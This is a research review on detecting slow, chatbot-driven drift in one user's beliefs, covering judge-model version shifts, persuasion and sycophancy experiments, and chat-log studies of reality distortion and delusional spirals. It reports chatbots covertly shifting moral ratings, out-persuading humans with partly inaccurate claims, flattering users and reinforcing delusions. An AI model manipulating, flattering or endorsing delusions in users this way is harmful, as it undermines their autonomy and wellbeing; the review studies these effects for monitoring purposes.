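Role-play and hypotheticals cause errors in both directions. Marta might ask for help with a speech against legalisation because her debating club has assigned her that side. The rater needs an option for text that doesn't express the user's own view, and the monitor should exclude those conversations. If excluded conversations make up a third of the total, detection takes 50% more calendar time.

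If Marta picks up a phrase such as "dying with dignity" from the chatbot, a rater could take it as a sign that she supports assisted dying. An operator can test for this by replacing the phrase with a neutral one and rescoring the conversation. If the score drops, the rater was responding partly to vocabulary.

A change of topic can look like drift even when every conversation is scored correctly. Suppose Marta averages 0.3 when discussing terminal cancer and −0.2 when discussing psychiatric illness. If the share of her conversations about cancer rises from half to three-quarters, her overall average rises by 0.125, slightly more than in the model swap, even though her views on both kinds of case are unchanged. Separate baselines for the two kinds of case would solve this, but each would have fewer scores.

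No published study appears to have measured how often language models make these mistakes when they score real users' opinions over time.

### When the scoring model changes

An update to the language model that rates the conversations can produce a step in every user's scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such updates on a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. Each caused a different problem:

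- Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- Moving from Gemma 3 to 4 lowered scores on a specially built test set, but the average change on a wider sample was small enough to be chance. The order of the proposals changed considerably.
- After the move from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores in the wider sample were the same number. The model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal.

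Those standard deviations describe differences between proposals. One person's scores probably vary less than scores across many people, so an equal change in the rater could look larger relative to the usual variation in Marta's stream. The Mistral failure would be harder to notice, because the monitor detects changes in scores and that rater gives almost everything the same score.

Changing the version of a grading model can also shift scores substantially in education. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. All five version changes in the study shifted the grades, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a school had graded one year's essays before the largest change and the next year's after it, the grades would have fallen by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

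Sunkavalli's results support rescoring old conversations after an update, as suggested in an earlier section. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100. Calibrating the scores against human grades reduced the false decline from 133 points to 0.1, but the models still disagreed about individual essays. Zhang and Yang likewise found that converting old scores to new ones with a single formula removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals. If an update changes how the conversations rank, the operator has to rescore the whole record with the new model.

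Switching to a different company's model is even riskier. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different providers score companies' earnings calls on 13 measures, including sentiment and uncertainty. The rank correlation between models averaged only 0.52. If belief scores varied as much, a new provider's model could flag a largely different set of users. An operator can avoid unplanned changes by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

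### How much survey answers fluctuate

Researchers often judge text scores by how well they match survey answers, but these answers also vary without any lasting change in belief. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how much of the change in people's answers persists. They used 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, in which the same Americans were interviewed three times, two years apart.

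Suppose someone answered the same survey question in 2006, 2008 and 2010. If people actively update their beliefs, part of any change between 2006 and 2008 should last, so the 2010 answer should be closer to the 2008 answer than to the 2006 one. If people have settled views and their answers fluctuate around them, the 2006 and 2008 answers should predict the 2010 answer equally well. Kiley and Vaisey found a complex pattern that fitted settled views somewhat better than active updating.

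*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) challenges the conclusion that lasting change is rare after the early years. Using six long-running panels, it argues that studies covering only a few years miss changes that follow major life transitions. The two findings are compatible if most opinions remain stable for years and then change after events such as a divorce or a bereavement. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* describes a similar consensus among sociologists that people sometimes change substantially but persistent change in adulthood is uncommon.

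Settled views make a fixed baseline more useful to a belief monitor, because most people would stay near it. They also make alarms harder to trust, because real changes would be rare compared with temporary fluctuations. A reviewer can apply the same three-interview logic by asking Marta about assisted dying soon after an alarm and again some months later. If her answer has returned to its old level, the alarm was probably triggered by a fluctuation. However, panel interviews are too far apart to show how much answers vary from week to week.

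### Asking instead of reading

A short survey question avoids most of the problems with interpreting a conversation, because Marta states her own position and the wording stays the same, but it yields fewer scores. By the first-order formula, evidence of a shift grows in proportion to the number of scores times the square of their correlation with the belief. Ten conversations a month with a correlation of 0.45 contribute 10 × 0.45², or about 2 units, while a perfectly accurate monthly question contributes 1. A weekly question with a correlation of 0.8 contributes about 2.8, so it would provide more evidence than the conversations if Marta kept answering.

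These figures favour conversations over the survey question if errors in the conversation scores are independent. When errors persist from one conversation to the next, more conversations help less and the survey question becomes more valuable. The survey question also lets the operator check the conversation scores. If Marta's conversation score rises for months while her survey answers stay level, the rater may be picking up new vocabulary or greater openness rather than a change in her beliefs.

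Asking people about a belief can also change it, because someone who has to explain an opinion may notice gaps in their reasoning and become less sure. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this in a study of how conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants normally described a theory they believed, wrote out their evidence, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and then talked to an AI that argued against the theory. Their confidence fell by 10.9 points.

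Another 137 participants rated their belief before writing out the evidence, and their confidence fell by 10.3 points. They started at 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the usual order, a difference that could be due to chance. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so question order may still have a smaller effect.

In Costello and colleagues' study, participants rated a statement that often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might mean only that they had given up one argument. When the researchers left that evidence out of the statement, confidence still fell, by 13.3 points. In a second experiment, confidence fell by just 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Rating a belief twice in one session therefore seems to change the average very little.

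This doesn't show how answering the same question every week for a year affects someone's answers. Marta might think about assisted dying more often because the survey keeps raising it, or repeat her previous answer to appear consistent. An operator could test for such effects by randomly assigning some users to answer weekly and others to answer only at the start and end of the year, then comparing their final answers.

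### Separating drift from revision

Even an accurate score shows only that a belief has moved. In the BeliefShift benchmark, Myakala and colleagues also try to distinguish drift from revision, using the fictional users described at the start. The sessions are scripted. In three types, the user keeps a belief, revises it after new evidence, or contradicts an earlier statement. A fourth type introduces no evidence but sets up a conversation in which a chatbot might nudge the user. Seven language models read the dialogues and estimated the user's stance after each session.

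In BeliefShift, the models tracked revisions well. With access to five relevant earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect, meaning its error averaged 17% of the size of the true change. In PUPPET, GPT-4o's average error was about 90% of the average change. Much of this gap probably comes from how the correct answers were obtained. BeliefShift's annotators judged the correct stance from the same text the models read, so a model succeeds by interpreting expressed belief as the annotators do. PUPPET's participants reported their own beliefs, which the text may not have revealed.

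The benchmark's measure of drift, the Drift Coherence Score, doesn't do what its name promises. It uses only the sessions without new evidence and equals

1 − average cosine similarity between the model's estimated change and the annotated change

Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a user drifts from 0.1 to 0.3 without any evidence. A model that correctly tracks this drift has a cosine similarity of 1 and scores 0, which Myakala and colleagues interpret as the model actively pushing the user. A model that misses the drift scores 1, which is meant to be the ideal score. A model that estimates a change in the wrong direction scores 2, which is outside the stated range of 0 to 1.

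The formula is flawed even if there is little annotated change in these sessions, as Myakala and colleagues expect. If the annotated change is exactly zero, every model scores 1, whatever it estimates. If the change is tiny, the score depends on its direction, which may be annotation noise, because cosine similarity largely ignores size. The models also estimated stances from finished dialogues, so they could not have influenced the users.

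The Evidence Sensitivity Index comes closer to separating the two. It is the rate at which a model changes its estimate by more than 0.15 in sessions with new evidence, minus the rate in sessions without any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 with access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o 0.42 and the smallest Llama model 0.19. But a model could score well without recognising evidence, because users' views moved further in the sessions that contained it. Correctly following a user who drifted without new evidence also lowers a model's score.

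A better benchmark would score how well a model tracks a user's stance, whatever caused it to change, separately from how well it judges the evidence in the conversation. For tracking, it could use the error measure from the revision sessions in the drift sessions too, with a minimum denominator for users who barely moved. It could then ask the model which sessions contained new evidence and whether the chatbot had left out relevant evidence on the other side.

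## How far controlled experiments move people, and for how long

A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind about a political issue can move them about 10 points on a 100-point scale in 15 minutes. Roughly 40% of that effect remains after a month, and about 15% after ten months. Chatbots not told to promote a particular belief have smaller effects. In the clearest trial, which lasted three weeks, a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation appeared early and then held steady. Marta's monitor is supposed to detect the effect of months of pressure on the same belief in the same people, but no controlled experiment appears to have tested this against a comparison group.

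### Moral judgements two weeks later

The experiment that comes closest to showing a lasting change in values took place at the University of Hong Kong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to shift the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

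The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Only 26 of the 47 people who returned had ratings on both sides of 5, so Teng and colleagues analysed them separately as well as the full group.

| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards leniency | 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
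| Neutral chat | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks. The averages moved a little further between the second and third ratings, but the change in both directions was well within what chance could produce.

A bigger problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion. Someone whose settled view of an act is 6.5 may rate it 7.5 on a harsh day and 6.5 two weeks later. This regression to the mean doesn't show up in the table's average for neutral conversations, because that average combines high ratings, which tend to fall, with low ratings, which tend to rise.

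In their supplement, Teng and colleagues split the neutral acts by whether their initial rating was above or below 5, and conclude that regression to the mean doesn't explain the results. Their case is reasonable for the immediate effect, because ratings changed over five minutes on the acts the chatbot argued about but not on the matching neutral ones. However, the leniency result only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

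The two-week result is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, scores for the neutral acts that had started above 5 fell significantly, while scores for the acts the chatbot had argued about held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that persuasion lasted, but the fall in the neutral scores also narrowed the gap between the two groups. People probably remembered their first rating when they gave the second one minutes later, which would have delayed the regression until the follow-up. The supplement doesn't compare the first and last ratings across the split groups, which would be the useful test.

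Their main comparison at two weeks (p = 0.043) has the same flaw. For the acts the chatbot argued about, any movement in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, so regression to the mean adds to the score. For the neutral acts, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so regression mostly cancels out.

The neutral chats also never mentioned the act, so even the immediate effect could come partly from thinking about the act for five minutes. A better experiment would choose the direction of persuasion at random, regardless of the starting rating, and have the comparison chatbot discuss the same act without taking a side. This study is decent evidence that a short conversation can shift a moral rating, but poor evidence that the shift lasts two weeks.

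### Political persuasion fades, but not completely

The largest political experiments avoid the regression problem by randomly assigning people to a persuasive conversation or a comparison condition. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, agreement rose by 11.8 points for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o and 10.5 for GPT-4.5. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

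A later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), had a much longer follow-up. The experiments compared AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world-champion debaters, on ten UK policy issues. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans, and beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points in the first experiment.

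Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to the AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked to humans, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the AI's remaining advantage.

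The two follow-ups together suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. If it kept shrinking to 39% of its size every month, less than 1% would be left after five months, but about 15% was left after a median of ten months. This is only a rough picture because the experiments used different models and issues, but the rate of fading affects how much the effects of a series of conversations could add up.

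In a separate experiment in the 2026 study, people who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the comparison group did. About four and a half months later, when participants had a new £1 to divide, the effect was no longer detectable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour, but they were uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes. A monitor that tracks only Marta's opinions could therefore miss a change in what she does.

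In the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation when it could write freely. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters after coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants largely could not tell them apart. To distinguish drift from revision, a reviewer would therefore also have to check whether the facts that changed Marta's mind were true.

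### Influence without a target belief

The models in those experiments were instructed to argue for a position. Most people's chatbots aren't, and their influence is more likely to come from habits such as agreeing too readily. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison groups of the experiments on this kind of influence. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people in the US to a sycophantic chatbot (one that affirms the user's views), a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

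In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. At the start, most people preferred to take a personal problem to a friend rather than to a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (0.19 between-person standard deviations) among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The gap appeared early and lasted all three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, by a similar amount, but they didn't become more certain of their views or less intellectually humble than the neutral group.

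Evidence on the effects of single sycophantic conversations is mixed. In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that affirming responses made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But in an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in blaming the other person and no loss of perspective-taking.

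Conversation topics can matter as much as the chatbot's manner. In a 28-day trial with OpenAI, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, 981 participants said whether they would choose AI for discussing personal issues.

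| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% in the personal group and barely changed in the non-personal group. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but the differences in AI preference remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers. The open-ended result is the most relevant to ordinary use, because nobody told those participants to discuss their feelings. The trial had no follow-up, so it can't show whether people went back to their old preferences once they stopped talking to ChatGPT every day. The analysis also mostly covers those of the 2,539 initial participants who kept up the routine.

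These trials mainly measured how people feel about chatbots as confidants, and an effect on those feelings doesn't imply an effect on Marta's views about assisted dying. A group average could also miss sycophantic influence on opinions. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would make Marta more supportive of legalisation and an opponent more opposed, and the two shifts would cancel in the average. In PUPPET, the dataset from the previous section, the average movement was nearly five times as large when direction was ignored. To detect sycophantic influence, researchers would need to measure movement relative to each person's starting view, with a comparison group to account for regression to the mean.

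### Does repetition add up?

If a chatbot nudges people's beliefs slightly for a month, the effects could add up, level off, or fade as people get used to the chatbot. To find out which happens, researchers need to measure the same belief several times and include a control group that isn't nudged. Each existing study lacks some part of this design.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) has the schedule best suited to studying gradual drift. In it, 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with one of four language models once a week for four weeks, keeping the same topic and model throughout. After each session, they rated from 0 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how much of their original conviction remained.

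Those ratings rely on people's judgment of how much they have changed, which they are likely to be bad at noticing. The ratings also don't show the direction of the change, and there is no control group because everyone talked to an AI. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered remain in the dataset, and those who found the conversations pointless or unpleasant may well have left. The dataset is still useful because the full transcripts are public. A research team could have a language model score each participant's stance in all four sessions and check whether the scores move steadily. Four scores are far too few to monitor one person, but the scores of all 770 participants together might show how stances typically change.

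Some attitudes keep rising over shorter periods. In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. With each session, participants' feeling of closeness to the model rose by 0.19 standard deviations, and their reported uptake of its advice rose by 0.08. The standard deviation here is the variation left within each person's answers after accounting for their own level and the trend, which is close to the unit a monitor uses.

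Akbulut and colleagues were mainly testing personalisation, but giving the model access to earlier sessions or the person's survey answers made no difference to the growth in closeness, so the growth seems to come from repeated exposure. The study had no group that went without AI, so some of the rise could come from answering the same questions every day. But people weren't simply giving higher ratings to everything, because their ratings of how appropriate the model's responses were stayed flat. Five sessions are too few to show where the growth stops.

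Longer studies suggest that the change may stop fairly soon. Apart from the early shift in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, most measures stayed flat or declined slightly from session to session. Only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot kept growing. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 110 users of AI companions who talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week. By the third week, their perceptions of it were converging on how they saw their own companion.

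In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a month-long study, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people to judge whether news items were real or fake, discuss them with a chatbot and judge them again, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. The conversations raised accuracy by 22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 percentage points, respectively. Rani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's persuasive effect may have strengthened, although the gain fell in week 2 before rising in week 4.

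However, the gain depends on where people started. Compared with week 0, accuracy before the conversations was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4. Adding the gains puts accuracy after the conversations about 4 points lower in week 2 than in week 0, and about 3 points lower in week 4. The researchers had removed every item that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so accuracy after a conversation is a good measure of agreement with the chatbot, and it shows that agreement stayed flat or fell slightly.

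The same participants got worse at judging new items without help after each session. Their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, mostly because they missed more fakes. Dependence on the chatbot could explain the drop, but so could harder items or boredom, since each week used different items and there was no comparison group.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with them. This design could separate the effect of a stronger influence from the effect of a longer one. Akbulut and colleagues summarise the results as some effects on attachment to the AI. The same design would work for opinions if the strength of the chatbot's slant were varied instead.

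### What the fading rate implies

Until someone runs that trial, the follow-ups on political persuasion give a rough idea of how small shifts might add up. Suppose each conversation shifts Marta by 0.02 standard deviations, and 39% of any shift remains after a month. If she has a conversation every three days, 91% of her accumulated shift remains by the next one. Her total shift then levels off at 0.02/(1 − 0.91), or about 0.22 standard deviations, and most of it occurs within three months.

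Suppose instead that 15% of each push is permanent and the rest fades faster, so that 39% of the push still remains after a month. This fits the ten-month result better. The permanent part adds 0.003 standard deviations per conversation, or 0.36 over a year's 120 conversations, and the temporary part levels off at about 0.14. Marta would have moved by 0.50 after a year and would still be moving. Both assumptions predict the same remaining effect at one month, so trials that stop there can't distinguish a harmless plateau from the continuing drift a monitor is designed to catch.

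Both calculations assume that the hundredth push works as well as the first. That can't hold for strong persuasion, because people run out of room to move and have heard the arguments before. Under the first assumption, pushes of 12.9 points would level off at over 140 points on a 100-point scale. Later pushes might work as well as the first if the influence is weak and takes a different form in each conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

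### Effects in monitor units

To convert the political effects into detection delays, we need to know how much one person's rating varies when their view hasn't changed. The experiments don't measure this directly. In PUPPET, the change between two ratings had a standard deviation of 22.4 points. If all of that were noise, a single rating would have a standard deviation of 22.4/√2, or about 16 points. Some of the variation was real change, so 16 is probably too high.

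The table uses that figure for the political effects and the reported standard deviations for the others. It assumes γ = 1,000, independent scores, a known baseline and a CUSUM designed for each shift. The delays for lasting shifts are calculated with the same continuous formulas as in the earlier delay table, and those for continuing growth with the ramp formula.

| Effect | Size in standard deviations | Delay in scores |
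|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion, if the immediate effect lasted | 0.81 | 15 |
| Political persuasion, with 39% remaining | 0.31 | 60 |
| Political persuasion, as measured after 5–10 months | 0.12 | 200 |
| Sycophantic chatbot, preference for AI advice | 0.19 | 120 |
| Closeness to the AI, if growth continues | 0.19 per session | 10 |
| Closeness to the AI, if growth stops after five sessions | 0.76 | 16 |
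| Taking up AI advice, if growth continues | 0.08 per session | 19 |
| Taking up AI advice, if growth stops after five sessions | 0.32 | 60 |

Marta's monitor would usually miss the effect of a single persuasive conversation. It needs about 15 scores to flag the immediate effect, but she has only ten conversations a month, and more than half of the effect has faded by the time it has enough scores. The effect remaining after ten months would take another 20 months to flag, or about nine if the true standard deviation were 8 points instead of 16.

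The sycophancy result is also uncertain, because the shift of 0.19 standard deviations is measured against the variation between people. One person's answers probably vary less. If their standard deviation is half as large, the shift is 0.38 standard deviations for that person, and the detection delay drops from 120 scores to 47.

For advice uptake, the delay is 19 sessions if growth continues but triples if growth stops after the fifth session, which is when the trial ended. The trial also had no baseline period before exposure. All the delays assume direct answers to questions. If the monitor had to infer the same attitudes from conversations with a correlation of 0.45, the 19 sessions would become about 32.

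These delays are for the average person, but a monitor tracks individuals. The remaining 1.9 points of political persuasion could mean that everyone moved by 1.9 points, in which case individual monitoring is close to useless. They could also mean that one person in 20 moved by 38 points and nobody else moved, in which case a monitor could flag the people affected within about three scores.

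## What chat logs from deployed systems reveal

Chat logs record what people say to AI systems when no researcher has chosen the topic or told the chatbot what to argue. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, fewer than one conversation in a thousand shows a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. In logs from people who became delusional, the chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's next ones. But no published study appears to have used logs to track a particular belief in ordinary users for months, as Marta's monitor would have to do.

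### Single conversations on Claude.ai

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions had Claude models grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion: the chatbot could lead the user to a false belief, for example by confirming that the user's colleagues are spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands a moral judgement to the chatbot, for example by asking whether their partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
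- Action distortion: the user lets the chatbot make or carry out a personal decision, for example by sending a break-up message that it wrote.

The models graded the potential for each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. The grades measure potential because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or does afterwards. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

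In 0.048% of conversations, the text suggested that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The researchers found no case in which a user had visibly adopted a distorted value judgement. This is weak reassurance about someone like Marta, because the researchers' method could detect such a change only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation.

The overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for healthcare, and about 5% for society and culture, where Marta's conversations would probably belong.

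In validation tests, over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. Severe cases are also so rare that small errors matter. If the grader wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

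Privacy rules confined the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow a person over time. Suppose every user has 120 conversations a year, as Marta does. If severe conversations fall on users at random, about 9% of users have at least one in a year. If all the severe conversations belong to people whose every conversation is severe, fewer than one user in 1,000 is affected. The 0.076% figure fits both cases, which call for very different responses.

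Examining one transcript at a time is an even more serious limitation when drift is slow, because Marta's chatbot could nudge her slightly in all 120 conversations without any one of them seeming more than mild.

### Rising rates and higher ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

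The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone should have caused a more sudden rise. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the increase either, since the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

The makeup of the sample may have changed in other ways. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have potential for distortion and another 400 were rated to complain about useless answers. If a better model halves the complaints, the share with potential for distortion rises from 5% to 6.25%, though their number stays at 50. More vulnerable people may also have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The trend is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that Claude was distorting the beliefs of more users.

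The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations with potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, and for those where the transcript suggested that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, probably because many of them said they regretted it.

These ratings make it more plausible that a provider releasing its highest-rated version would unintentionally select for influence, but they don't show how the same users would have rated a less distorting reply.

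The researchers tested the selection pressure more directly with a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as the average reply. At least on these artificial prompts, the preference model would neither have made the problem much worse nor have corrected it.

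### Nineteen people with delusional episodes

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) follows 19 people through their donated chat logs, which contain 390,447 messages. The donors came through media contacts and a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. The model flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. A companion paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), covers the labelling method and the conversations in more detail.

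Mehta and colleagues then built a latent-state model, which uses hidden running totals to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. There is one total for each pathway of influence: chatbot to user, user to chatbot, user to self and chatbot to self. Before each user message, the chatbot-to-user total is updated as follows:

z(new) = e^(−λ) × (z(old) + delusional chatbot messages since the user's last message)

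Like an EWMA, this total gives the most weight to recent messages. The decay rate λ sets how fast the weight on older messages falls, and a separate coefficient sets how strongly the total affects the odds of a delusional message.

By the model's average estimates, a user has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion when neither side has done so yet. One delusional reply from the chatbot multiplies the odds by 1.7 for the user's next message, which raises the chance to about 8%. The multiplier falls to 1.25 for the message after that. If every reply endorses a delusion, the multiplier grows until it levels off at 2.5, for a chance of about 11%. The user's own earlier delusional messages would raise the chance further.

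The table shows all four pathways. Half-lives are counted in messages from the speaker being influenced, and the multipliers are calculated from the average coefficients.

| Pathway | Half-life | Effect of one delusional message on the odds at the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | × 1.7 |
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | × 3.5 |
| User to self | 2.40 | × 2.1 |
| Chatbot to self | 2.52 | × 2.6 |

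Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted longer. On average across the conversations, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

These half-lives are far too short to describe drift like Marta's. Less than 2% of a chatbot message's direct effect remains by the fifth user message after it. The model also resets every total to zero when a new conversation starts, so it can't detect any influence that carries over from one day to the next.

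Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot affected users by refitting the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. The full model fitted much better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters, so chance is not a credible explanation. But the improvement is spread over about 181,000 user messages, so including the pathway raises the probability that the model assigns to a typical user message by only about 0.8%.

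Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction doesn't prove causation. Suppose a user has a three-week manic episode, during which both the user and the chatbot write more delusional messages. A delusional reply from the chatbot is then a sign that the episode is under way, so it would help predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on the user. The model can't rule this out, because it gives each person a fixed underlying tendency and lets the influence of their own past messages fade within a few turns.

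The labelling could also have created some of the dependence. The labelling model received the three preceding messages along with each target message, so a delusional chatbot reply might have made it more likely to label an ambiguous user reply as delusional.

### What a sample chosen for harm can show

Researchers could test a monitor on the 19 chat records from people who came to harm, to see whether it would have raised an alarm and how early. They could not learn how often it would raise false alarms, because the sample includes nobody who received similar replies and was unharmed.

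Labelling errors make false alarms a particular concern. A third of the user messages that the labelling model flagged as delusional were not delusional by the majority view of three human raters, and the model missed a fifth of those that were (precision 0.67, recall 0.80). The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

If those rates hold across the dataset, the model wrongly flags about 6% of the user messages that endorse no delusion. If one in 1,000 messages from ordinary users endorsed a delusion, nearly 99% of the flags would be false at the same error rates. A monitor that compares users with their own baselines could tolerate a steady rate of false flags, but these would add noise and slow detection. Mehta and colleagues say their labelling method is unsuitable for screening the population or for automated enforcement.

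Some of the delusional conversations seem to have begun as role-play or fiction. Excluding role-play from Marta's scores, as suggested earlier, would therefore hide the start of a delusional spiral. It would be safer to leave role-play out of the belief score but track how often it occurs and whether she still treats it as fiction.

### Changes dated to an AI release

Researchers who can't follow individuals can check whether a whole population changed when a new AI system came out. This is easier than monitoring for drift, because the researchers know which date to test.

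In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of diversity in people's ideas. They suspected a feedback loop in which AI models learn from what people write, repeat it to them and then learn from what they write next. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that gave free access to OpenAI's GPT models. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured how far apart the concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

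The study used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend changes slope at a chosen date. The reasoning is that most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend when the site switched to a new GPT version suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward at all three switches, but at one switch, four of the six measures showed no significant change. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. All six measures fell after updates, but only two falls were significant, and the fall in the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

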